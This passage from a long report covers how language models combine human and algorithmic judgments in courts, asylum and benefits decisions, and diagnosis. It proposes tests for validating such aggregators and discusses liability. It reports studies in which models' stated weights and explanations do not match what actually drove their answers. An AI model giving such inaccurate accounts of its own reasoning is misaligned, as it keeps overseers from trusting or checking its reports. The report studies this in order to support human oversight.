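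That distinction rests almost entirely on the judge's own account. A judge could sincerely list several other factors and still have chosen six years instead of four because of the score. In the SCHUFA case, the European court could at least consider how lenders treated low credit scores in general, whereas a sentencing court has only one defendant and one sentence to consider.

### A score blended into prose

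Suppose a language model prepares a one-page summary for the judge. The officer wrote that the defendant has a job offer, can live with his sister and missed two appointments last year. The defendant's COMPAS score is 9 out of 10. The model writes, "Despite some family support, the defendant has a history of non-compliance and presents a high risk to the community."

The summary omits the job offer and describes two missed appointments as a "history of non-compliance". The model might have written the same sentence without the score, or the score might have led it to read the officer's notes more harshly. A judge who cites this history as an independent factor would appear to comply with *Loomis*, but might be counting the score twice. In the 2024 betting experiment, models favoured algorithms over human experts in predicting reoffending, so a summary could also favour the score without anyone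 intending it.

The summary might also leave out the court's warnings, because they are the same standard paragraphs in every report.

A court could test how much the model relies on the risk score by changing only the score in each file. Suppose the model recommends prison in 120 files with high scores. When the court reruns the files unchanged, 6 of those recommendations change to supervision. When it substitutes low scores, 36 do. The score was therefore determinative in about 30 of the 120 recommendations, or a quarter, regardless of the reasons in the model's output.

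This test can underestimate the score's influence. COMPAS draws partly on a person's criminal record, so the model may disregard a very low score next to a long record because it looks like a mistake. Smaller changes, such as replacing a 9 with a 6, are more believable. The test also doesn't measure what the judge did with the recommendation.

Keeping the score out of the model's input would be simpler. The model could summarise the officer's report, and the judge could read the score and its warnings on a separate sheet. The judge would still have to weigh the two, but that is already the judge's job under *Loomis*.

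Since July 2025, guidance has advised US federal judges not to delegate core judicial functions to AI and to check everything it produces, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. A judge who reads only a model's summary of a case and then writes the entire sentencing decision arguably follows this advice, even though the model has done much of the weighing of the evidence. The EU's AI Act classes AI that helps judges interpret facts and law as high-risk. The US federal task force on AI is also looking at probation and pretrial services, whose officers already use risk scores alongside their own judgment. A court that wanted a model to combine the two would probably start there.

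### An expert who checked his figures with a chatbot

Sometimes an expert witness combines a human and a machine judgment before the court sees either. Schopf (2024), a judge in Saratoga County, New York, ruled on such a case in *Matter of Weber*. A beneficiary of a family trust complained that the trustee had kept a property too long. According to *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, by the trustee's lawyers, Bond, Schoeneck & King, the beneficiary's expert calculated what the trust would have gained if the trustee had sold the property earlier and invested the money in a Vanguard index fund. He had cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. He could not recall the prompt he had used, according to the passage of the ruling that *AI as a Valuation Helper* (2024) reproduces.

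The judge himself asked Copilot, on three court computers, what $250,000 invested in the fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. The answers were about $949,000, $948,000 and $951,000.

The judge declined to accept the expert's figures blindly. According to *AI Evidence Requires Frye Hearing, New York Surrogate Court Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2024), he held that anyone who offers evidence created with AI must disclose this, and that the court must hold a Frye hearing to decide whether experts in the field generally accept the method. This is one county court's ruling, so it doesn't bind most other courts.

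The three answers differ by only 0.3%, which would hardly matter in a damages award, but the variation was a warning because the question has an exact answer that a spreadsheet would have given every time. The forgotten prompt seems more serious. If the expert pasted in his own total and asked whether it was right, Copilot may have just repeated his figure, much as GPT-4's "independent" diagnoses in the trial with 70 physicians often repeated the physician's. Without the prompt, nobody can tell whether the cross-check had any value.

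The law professor Eric Goldman argues in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report* that the ruling needed no special rule for AI, because experts must already explain their methods and a general reminder to "show their work" would have been enough. This is persuasive for an investment return, because the other side can redo the calculation. It is less persuasive when an expert asks a model to reconcile a pathologist's opinion with a classifier's output. The expert can disclose the prompt and the reply, and the court should want both, but neither shows how much weight the model gave each source.

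### Proposed Rule 707

US federal courts screen expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires it to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts and come from reliable methods, reliably applied. An expert who relies on AI has to satisfy this rule, but it's less clear what happens when AI output is presented without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a facial recognition result presented by someone who merely "pressed the button". The law professor Jeffrey Bellin, in an abstract quoted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

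Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's standards to AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* describes an example from the committee's notes, in which an AI report in a malpractice case concludes that a physician missed a diagnosis.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 isn't in force and may never be. The advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. On May 7, 2026, after receiving comments, the committee revised the text but decided not to advance it, and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the rule was then more than three years from the earliest date it could take effect.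 *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee met again on October 15 and opened with a panel on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

One of several objections to the proposed rule is that it is redundant. The American Bar Association takes this view because the existing expert rules already handle sophisticated computer analysis, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Those rules do handle it when an expert testifies, but the proposed rule is for cases where none does.

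Others doubt that the problem exists yet. One witness searched the case law up to January 2026 and found no attempt to offer a generative AI's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both accounts could be right, because the witness's finding covers only generative AI, which excludes facial recognition, and a search of court opinions misses evidence that nobody challenged.

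The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence. A rule that sets out how to admit AI output without an expert could be read as encouraging parties to leave the expert out. The revised text partly addresses this concern because it would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Other proof would be enough only in exceptional circumstances, and the draft note gives convincing validation tests and studies showing a low error rate as examples.

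Many commenters also thought that "machine-generated" covered too much. The committee switched to "artificial intelligence", defined as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. This definition is still broad enough to include a simple scoring formula.

For a model that combines judgments, the most useful part of the draft is its list of things a judge should consider. These include whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances like those of the case, whether the output can be reproduced or audited, and whether independent evaluators have had access to the system. If a hospital offered a model's combined diagnosis as evidence, tests of the classifier alone would not validate the process. The combined answer can be less accurate than the classifier, as it was in Kim's chemical plant, so the classifier's record could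 overstate the reliability of the diagnosis.

In criminal trials, a model's report that includes an analyst's opinion raises a further problem, because the defendant could cross-examine neither the analyst nor the model. Furman's report discusses *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), in which a forensic expert told the jury what an absent analyst had found. The US Supreme Court held that passing on statements made for use in a prosecution violated the defendant's right to confront witnesses. A model's report would put the analyst's opinion before the jury in much the same way, so prosecutors would probably have to call the analyst.

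Bellin looks for an answer in the rule against hearsay, or second-hand statements, as his title, *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*, indicates. The committee thought this rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Ontario is drafting its own rules for civil cases. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the province's Civil Rules Committee expected to have a text in November.

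Even if the US adopted Rule 707, it would not cover a case like *Loomis*. The Federal Rules of Evidence generally don't apply at sentencing, and they don't govern state courts or most administrative tribunals.

### Asylum summaries and unemployment rulings

Two government agencies have adopted language models for decisions about individuals, though published descriptions of the tools mention no risk score.

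| | UK asylum summary tool | Nevada unemployment appeals tool |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | Interview transcripts | Hearing transcripts, documents, state law and past appeals |
| What it writes | A summary | A draft ruling |
| Who decides | A caseworker | A referee, who must sign the ruling |
| Published accuracy | Specialists rejected 9% of summaries | The contract requires 90% correct decisions |

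The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers the British tool and a second one that searches and summarises policy information about applicants' countries. In pilots between May and December 2024, the first tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case, according to EIN, an immigration law information service.

Specialists checked every summary before a caseworker used it. They removed 9% for errors or missing information, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Even after this check, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. The time saved may therefore be smaller in routine use, where caseworkers would have to find the faulty summaries themselves. If checking a summary against the transcript took 23 minutes, it would cancel the saving.

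In *Asylum*, an answer to Parliament, the responsible minister (Norris, 2025) expected a full rollout of the summary tool early in 2026. In April, an MP asked how the Home Office was monitoring the tool's "early stages of use". Norris replied that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim.

A summary can still affect the decision. Asylum claims often depend on whether the applicant's account is consistent. If an applicant says that the police came "around March, maybe later" and the summary gives only "March", a document dated May will seem to contradict the account. A legal opinion quoted by EIN states that both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider". When the two summaries conflict, for example because the applicant fears the police but the country information describes them as protective, the caseworker may be comparing two texts written by language models.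 Applicants are not told when the tools are used, according to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, so they can hardly correct a mistake in either summary.

Nevada's tool goes further by drafting the decision itself. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* described the plan in 2024 for a Google model to retrieve relevant passages from a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, and use them to write a ruling. The state tested the tool on old appeals. The Nevada Independent reports that the tool sometimes referred to the wrong law and did not gather information from all the documents. The employment agency says it has fixed these problems.

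According to an Associated Press story in the Arab Times, *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026), low accuracy delayed the $2.6 million project, but the agency was rolling out the tool by March 2026. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, describes the tool as already in place and criticizes the lack of an opt-out for claimants.

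According to Carson Now, the 90% in the contract means that state workers judged nine out of ten decisions correct. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If 80% of appeals failed, a program that rejected every appeal would be right 80% of the time. At 90% accuracy, referees would also have to find about 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000 appeals. If they caught half, 50 claimants or employers would receive a wrong ruling signed by a referee.

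The model's described inputs don't include the referee's view of the case, so the model can't copy it. But a referee who reads a finished draft may adopt its conclusion. Nevada could check for this by having referees record a provisional decision after the hearing, before they open the draft. If the signed rulings matched the draft in most of the cases where the provisional decision had differed from it, the agency would know that the model's drafts were determining the outcomes of appeals.

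## How the weighting could be validated

Having referees record a provisional decision before they open a draft is one part of a test of how an aggregator weighs its sources. The experiments described so far include most of the other parts, but none included the whole test for one system. A hospital could run the whole test on stored cases whose true diagnoses are now known, before any patient depends on the result.

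### A test protocol

Take the assistant from the opening example, which combines a radiologist's opinion with an image classifier's output.

1. Collect the radiologist's opinion, the classifier's output and the model's unaided answer separately, before any of them can influence another. Later agreement that these records don't support is probably copying.
2. Send the model identical prompts again. The share of answers that change shows how much the model varies by chance.
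3. Compare the combined answer with each source alone, with the unaided model and with a simple formula trained on other cases. This reveals an aggregator that adds nothing or does harm.
4. Swap the labels, so that the radiologist's statement appears under the classifier's name and the reverse, and change nothing else. Any difference beyond chance is weight that the model gives to the name.
5. Replace one source's correct judgment with a wrong one, and in other cases its wrong judgment with the correct one. This exposes harmful acceptances and missed corrections. Then do the same with the other source.
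6. Compare the stated probabilities and the errors with the true diagnoses, for all patients and for each group of patients. Good averages can hide a group that the system serves badly.
7. Run the test again after any change to the model, the prompt or the classifier, because each can change the weighting.

The identical repeats matter because an accuracy score can stay the same while the answers change. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave GPT-4o 50 reasoning questions, then relabelled the answer options and asked again. It got 39 right both times, but five correct answers had become wrong and five wrong ones had become correct. Another answer switched from one wrong option to a different wrong one, so relabelling changed 11 answers in total, whereas repeating the original prompt changed four. The researchers picked this example because it was striking. In a group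 of 13 other model versions, relabelling changed hardly more answers than repetition did.

The simple formula gives the aggregator a fair opponent. A suitable one here would be

log (combined odds) = *a* + *b* × log (classifier's odds) + *c* × *r*

where *r* is 1 if the radiologist reports disease and 0 otherwise, and a program fits *a*, *b* and *c* to past cases. The number *b* can correct an overconfident classifier, and *c* can allow for copying. In the earlier example of a flagged scan, the odds of disease are 36 times higher after an independent radiologist reports disease than after a clear report. If the radiologist repeats the flag half the time, they are only about 7 times higher. A formula trained on flagged scans would learn the lower figure without anyone having to measure how often the radiologist copies. Kim, whose aggregators fell short of the classifier in the chemical plant,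 did not test a learned formula, so it is unknown whether one would have done better there.

For the label swap, testers need statements that either source could have made, such as "probable tumour, upper left lung". A comment about remembering the patient would not work, because a classifier would never write one. Testers should also reverse the order of the sources. In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) asked GPT-4 to combine two numerical predictions and found that it gave less weight to the human's, especially when an error-prone human came second. The penalties were small, about 1.6 points out of 100 when the human's prediction came first and 2.5 when it came second.

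A validation should compare final diagnoses, because a label can change how a model rates a statement without changing what the model does with it. The models Satla and Nagaraj tested rated a text about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to the model itself instead of another model. In a matched test of 34 model versions, however, every version corrected every wrong answer under either label.

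Inserted errors should resemble the sources' real ones. Testers shouldn't assume that a model will reject an error just because the prompt contains the evidence against it. In one of Satla and Nagaraj's tests, models had to find the highest reward on a map. Compared with no directions, misleading directions reduced the success rate of Cohere's Command A by 19 percentage points and that of GPT-4.1-mini by 14, although the whole map and all the rewards were visible. Kim saw the same weakness with data from a machine that etches silicon wafers. Wrong advice overturned 6 of 23 correct diagnoses, while identical repeats overturned none.

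Testing a model on a few inserted errors can't establish that it is safe. Claude Opus 5.5 had 15 chances to accept the classifier's errors in the chemical plant and accepted none, but by Kim's interval its true rate of harmful acceptance could be as high as 20%.

Checking calibration also takes many cases. If the aggregator gives 100 patients an 80% probability of disease, the number who are ill could easily be anywhere from 72 to 88 by chance, even if that probability is correct. The figure can also be right for the whole group but wrong for both sexes, for example if 90% of the men and 70% of the women in an evenly split group turn out to be ill. Another check is to change only the patient's demographic description. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) includes a test of this kind, which places the description before an otherwise unchanged case. Age and sex affect the probability of many diseases,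 so a changed answer isn't always a fault, and testers need a physician to decide beforehand which changes would be justified.

Reruns need new cases as well as the old ones. The old cases show what the update changed, but a team that keeps adjusting the prompt until the assistant passes them will end up with one tailored to those cases.

### Measuring a source's influence

To find out how much a source influences the answer, a tester changes its judgment, leaves the rest of the prompt alone and measures how far the answer moves. If the model gives probabilities, the tester can compare that movement with the one that the source's track record justifies:

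relative influence = log (change in the model's odds) / log (change in the odds that the track record justifies)

The "change" is the odds after the substitution divided by the odds before it. A result of 1 means the source counts for as much as it should, and a result of 2 means it counts for twice as much on the logarithmic scale.

The table uses the same classifier and radiologist as the earlier example, with independent errors and 10% of patients ill. The model's answers are invented.

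| What the tester changes | Justified change in the probability of disease | The model's change | Relative influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radiologist's report, from clear to disease, on a flagged scan | 10% to 80% | 10% to 95% | 1.4 |
| The classifier's output, from no flag to a flag, when the radiologist reports disease | 10% to 80% | 80% to 95% | 0.4 |

The two sources should have equal influence here, but this model gives the radiologist too much and the classifier too little. When both report disease, the model answers 95%, which is only 15 points too high, and that error wouldn't show how uneven the weighting is.

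Models can also react differently to advice that supports their answer and advice that contradicts it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that opposing advice moved a model's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes's rule would, while supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far. A single average for each source would hide this difference, so testers should record whether the source agreed with the model's unaided answer.

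When a model gives only a diagnosis, testers must count how often the diagnosis changes and subtract the changes that occur when the same input is repeated. This misses any influence too weak to change the answer. Some models also provide the probabilities of the words they could have written, which can show weaker influences. Bajaj and Tiganj could get these probabilities for only one of their four models, Llama 3.3. On reading questions, a wrong answer from nine experts multiplied the odds of that answer by almost 3,000, while the same answer from nine other language models multiplied them by 40.

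For numerical predictions, Feng and colleagues used a measure that needs no second call to the model:

weight of source A = distance of B from the final answer / (distance of A + distance of B)

If the human predicts 40, the algorithm predicts 60 and the model answers 55, the answer is 15 from the human's prediction and 5 from the algorithm's, so the human's weight is 5 / (15 + 5), or 25%. However, the model might have answered 55 without seeing either prediction. The formula also gives the human 25% if the model answers 70, which no weighted average of 40 and 60 could produce. Changing one prediction and asking the model again avoids both problems.

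### Why asking for the weights is not enough

Asking the model how heavily it relied on each source would take much less work, but the reply may not match what the model did. In the betting experiment, the first eight models that Bo and colleagues tested expressed more trust in human experts than in algorithms. Yet in 35 of the 48 combinations of model and task, the model bet on the stronger predictor significantly more often when that predictor was the algorithm. Feng and colleagues also describe a mismatch between GPT-4's trust scores and its weights, but their evidence is weaker. When both predictors made large errors, the human label lowered the weight by 1.5 points and the trust score by 1.0, and only the change in weight was statistically significant.

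Explanations have similar problems. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models for the clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 medical exam questions. When they deleted the cited concepts from the questions one at a time, only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. In a comparable test of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by Afolabi and colleagues, removing a step of the stated reasoning changed the answer about 10% of the time.

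These figures probably make the explanations look worse than they are. If five findings all point to pneumonia, a model that uses all five will still answer pneumonia when one is missing. This could also explain why Bolla and colleagues found that deletions changed correct answers less often than incorrect ones. Aggregators have the same problem, because deleting the radiologist's opinion may not change the answer if the classifier agrees with it. Testers should therefore replace the opinion with its opposite and include cases where the sources conflict.

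An explanation that leaves out an influential fact is stronger evidence. In one medical question discussed in *Walk the Talk?* (2025), the patient's mental state on arrival affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer more than any other fact, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a check for such omissions in which the tester adds one detail, such as the word "secretly" in a story about someone who finishes a colleague's report. If the answer changes, a faithful explanation should mention the detail. A hospital could add a source's opinion to a case in the same way and, when the answer changes, count how often the explanation mentions that opinion's effect.

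*Self-Interpretability* (2025), however, concludes that language models can describe how they weigh factors in a decision. Researchers trained models to make choices, for example between two flats, using randomly generated weights for each feature. The models then had to report the weights, which they couldn't have guessed from common sense. A model might therefore learn to report its weighting of a radiologist and a classifier reasonably well. But the hospital would still have to measure their actual influence to check the report, and that measurement would make the report unnecessary.

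### What correlated experts are worth

An aggregator that gives each source the right weight by itself can still be overconfident if the sources make the same mistakes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much information such sources provide. Suppose *k* experts each estimate a number, their errors have the same variance σ², and each pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*. The error of their average then has the variance

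σ² × [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] / *k*

The average of *n* independent experts has an error variance of σ² / *n*. Setting the two equal gives the earlier formula for double counting, in which *n* is the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

As the group grows, *n* approaches 1/*ρ* and never exceeds it.

| Experts consulted | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.7 |
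|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Any number | No limit | 5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Two opinions with a correlation of 0.4 carry more information than ten with a correlation of 0.7. In the photograph experiment, the correlation between a person and a classifier was roughly 0.4.

Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, attribute much of the correlation between experts to their use of the same or closely related evidence. A hospital would therefore gain more from a physician who has examined the patient than from another who reads the scan that the classifier has already processed. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between medical experts' judgments, but the formula needs the correlation between their errors. The cited figures can't be used in its place, because two excellent experts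 will agree closely when both are usually right. Testers can calculate the correlation between errors only from cases with known answers.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine language models from seven families on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed. An aggregator that treated an answer as nearly certain because all nine models agreed on it would be badly overconfident.

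Explicit weights did little to solve this. The majority vote was 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been with independent judges. Across four datasets, standard methods, including weighting votes by accuracy, closed at most 11% of such gaps. Correlated sources can still be worth combining. The panel of 21 model configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026) was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but outperformed every member. In Kohli's study, the best of the nine judges did about as well as the panel or better. Only a direct comparison can show whether a combination beats its best source, because the correlation just indicates how confident to be when the sources agree.

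An average correlation can also hide errors that judges share on one group of cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) distinguishes judges that fail together on all kinds of cases from judges that fail together on one vulnerable subgroup. A radiologist and a classifier might make independent errors on most patients but both miss tumours in patients with scarred lungs, so testers should calculate the correlation separately for such groups.

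### How many cases the test needs

The main comparison is between the combined answer and the better source, and both face the same patients. When both are right or both are wrong, the case can't show which is better. A paired test therefore uses only the cases where exactly one is right. For the usual standards, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power), the number of cases is approximately

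7.85 × share of cases where exactly one is right / (difference in accuracy)²

If exactly one of the two answers is right in 10% of cases, and the hospital wants to detect an advantage of 3 percentage points, it needs 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.03², or about 870 cases. The result would depend on the roughly 87 cases where only one answer is right. The combined answer would be expected to be right in about 57 of those and wrong in about 30.

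| Share of cases where exactly one is right | To detect 2 points | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,960 | 870 | 310 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 1,740 | 630 |

More frequent disputes increase the number of cases needed because they add chance variation. In the chemical plant, either the combined answer or the classifier, but not both, was right in about 22% of cases. At that rate, detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy between them would take almost 2,000 cases.

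Most of the medical tests described so far were much smaller. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) had specialists review 300 cases from a South African hospital, a number they chose because of time and cost. That many cases would be enough to detect a difference of about 5 points at the lower rate of disputes, but a 3-point gain or loss could easily go unnoticed. A non-significant result in a test this size doesn't show that the aggregator is as good as the better source.

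Running each case 20 times measures the model's random variation more precisely, but it isn't a substitute for including more patients. A group that makes up a tenth of the patients would need 870 cases of its own, so a random sample would have to include 8,700 patients. The hospital should also use separate cases to decide which source is better. If it uses the test cases for this, the chosen source's score will be partly due to luck, and the aggregator will look worse than it is.

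### When the reference answer is another opinion

All these comparisons need a true diagnosis, and for many patients the best available substitute is the consensus of an expert panel. The panel will sometimes be wrong, and its errors don't affect every source equally. Radiologists on a panel have much the same training as the radiologist being tested, so they may misread a scan in the same way.

Suppose the radiologist, the classifier and the panel each make a yes-or-no diagnosis in the same 1,000 cases. The radiologist and the classifier are each actually correct in 850 cases, and the panel is correct in 900. The radiologist repeats 80 of the panel's 100 errors, while the classifier, whose errors are independent of the panel's, repeats 15.

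| | Truly right | Agrees with the panel when the panel is right | Agrees with the panel when the panel is wrong | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 85% | 830 | 80 | 91% |
| Classifier | 85% | 765 | 15 | 78% |

Two equally accurate sources appear to be 13 points apart. A formula trained on the panel's answers would give the radiologist too much weight, and an aggregator that deferred to the radiologist would look better than it was. Adding more cases wouldn't fix this, because the error is in the reference answers.

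Bassett and colleagues found signs of panel error. They took the 20 cases in which their panels of two specialists disagreed most with ten language models, and asked their most senior panels to decide. Measured against those decisions, nine of the ten models scored higher than the original panels, although the advantage was clear for only two, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. This doesn't show that the models are generally better than specialists, because choosing the cases with the most disagreement was bound to pick out many of the original panels' mistakes. The senior panels also saw the models' diagnoses before deciding, so the models may have influenced the decisions used to score them.

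When available, a biopsy result or the later course of the disease is a better reference than a panel's diagnosis. But doctors mostly biopsy patients already suspected of having the disease, so biopsy results are missing for most other patients. Where neither reference exists, a panel of physicians can decide the diagnosis. It should exclude the physicians under test and decide without seeing the sources' or the aggregator's answers. Testers can report the biopsy cases separately, because an aggregator that beats the classifier only on cases the panel decided may just be agreeing with doctors.

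### Formulas or model judgment

If the aggregator and the formula score about the same, the argument for the formula is that anyone can read its weights, calculate its output for a new case and get the same answer every time. After an error, the hospital can find out whether a weight or an input caused it. A language model's weighting can depend on a label or the order of two sentences, and each update to the model may change it.

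The argument for using a language model instead of a fixed formula is that the formula ignores any fact that nobody included in it. Paul Meehl, whose 1954 review favoured formulas, gave the classic example. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Similarly, the tumour board dropped its plan for more radiation after finding the patient's earlier dose. A language model can read such a fact in the notes even if nobody anticipated it, but it may also overrule the formula because of ordinary details that don't justify doing so.

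Testers could validate the weighting by examining the cases in which the model and the formula disagree. Physicians who don't know either answer could first mark the cases that contain an important fact that the formula omits. The testers would then delete that fact from each marked case and run the model again.

The results would favour the model if it outperformed the formula on new cases, mostly because of the marked ones, and lost that advantage when testers deleted the facts. That would show that the model overrules the formula for good reasons. If the model is right in only about half of the disagreements, or still overrules the formula after testers delete the facts, the formula is the better choice. The formula should also be preferred if the two perform equally well, because it is easier to check and cheaper to run.

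The existing evidence is mixed. In the forecasting study, a plain average of ten forecasts beat the forecast that a language model wrote after reading all ten. On chest X-rays, an agent trained on confirmed diagnoses beat a majority vote of its tools, though training gave it information about the tools that the vote lacked. Neither study tested its model with the decisive facts removed, so neither can show whether the model was responding to them.

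A hospital can also have a language model find signs of illness in the notes and a formula weigh them, as the San Diego sepsis system did, but that formula could use only the signs its designers had listed in advance. A hospital could let the model report to a physician anything else that seems important, without letting those reports change the formula's result, and then check how often they would have corrected it.

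## Who answers when the combined conclusion is wrong

Suppose that in the opening example, the language model followed the radiologist, who took the shadow for an old scar, rather than the classifier. It recommended another scan in a year, and the treating doctor signed the recommendation. The shadow was a tumour, and by the next scan the cancer had spread.

The patient could sue the doctor who signed, who is commonly considered responsible, but also the radiologist, the hospital, and the companies that developed the language model and the classifier. Each claim requires different proof, and the claim against the signing doctor is strongest if a careful doctor would have noticed the error.

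### What the patient would have to prove

In the United States, a patient who claims malpractice usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the care was worse than a reasonable professional would have given and that this caused the harm. In a product liability claim, the patient has to prove that the harm was caused by a defect in a product, such as a flawed design or inadequate warnings.

| Defendant | What the patient must prove | Main obstacle |
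|---|---|---|
| Treating doctor | A reasonable doctor would have investigated sooner despite the recommendation | The radiologist and the model both favoured waiting |
| Radiologist | A reasonable radiologist would not have dismissed the shadow as a scar | Competent radiologists miss some tumours |
| Hospital | An employee was negligent, or the hospital chose, tested or set up the assistant carelessly | The hospital holds most of the evidence |
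| Model developer | The model was defective, and the defect led to the recommendation | One wrong answer doesn't prove a defect |
| Classifier's maker | A defect in the classifier caused the harm | The classifier was right |

A wrong opinion isn't necessarily negligent. The radiologist in the earlier calculations had a sensitivity of 80%, so would miss 20 of every 100 tumours. When that radiologist cleared a patient whom the classifier had flagged, the probability of cancer was about 10%. Without mentioning the language model, the treating doctor could argue that waiting a year for a scan was reasonable at that probability, and the patient's expert could reply that the scan should have been done much sooner.

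Proving that the delay caused the harm can be just as hard. Suppose that 60 of 100 such patients would survive with prompt treatment, but only 35 after a year's delay. Of the 65 who die after the delay, 25 (38%) would have lived with prompt treatment, which is less than half. A family that has to show that the delay probably caused the death would therefore lose, although some states compensate people for the lost chance of survival.

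The claim against the model's developer would need evidence from many cases, because even an excellent model is wrong about some patients. The patient's lawyers might show that the model usually sides with clinicians even when the classifier has the better record. In many states they would also have to show that a safer design was available, such as a formula with learned weights, or a screen that shows both opinions and lets the doctor resolve the disagreement. The developer could reply that the hospital wrote the prompt. US courts also haven't settled when software counts as a product.

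No court appears to have decided a case in which a language model combined a clinician's opinion with an algorithm's output and the result harmed a patient. Such harm may still have occurred. Most malpractice cases settle out of court, and the rest can take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026).

### How often doctors catch the error

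Holding the signing doctor responsible makes most sense if doctors usually notice when a model is wrong, and rules that require human oversight assume that they do. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. They then saw the answer from CORA, an assistant running on Llama 4 Scout, and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and kept or changed their own.

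The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The published counts imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have done better on average by copying it.

The important cases for liability are the 92 of 736 decisions in which CORA was wrong. The physicians were right in 48 of these before they saw CORA's answer and in 31 afterwards. As the last check on its answers, they stopped about a third of its errors.

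How they reacted depended strongly on the citations.

| Physician's view of the citations | Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | Corrected a wrong answer when CORA was right |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| None supported it | 23 of 25 (92%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

Physicians in this study who thought they had found support for a wrong answer usually accepted it, even though citations are supposed to help them check answers. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so this doesn't prove that the citations caused the errors. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely to see support. The first column also covers only 48 decisions. Six of the 23 harmful changes happened when CORA was right, so physicians, like models, sometimes abandon a correct answer without bad advice.

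The treating doctor in the lung case also saw the radiologist's opinion, which appeared to support the model's conclusion. That opinion may be even more persuasive than a textbook passage, although nobody seems to have tested this.

Training in the use of AI may not be enough. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these three cases, in which a woman had drooping eyelids and antibodies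 typical of myasthenia gravis. The altered recommendation suggested the nerve disease ALS instead and cited a muscle test that was not in the case file.

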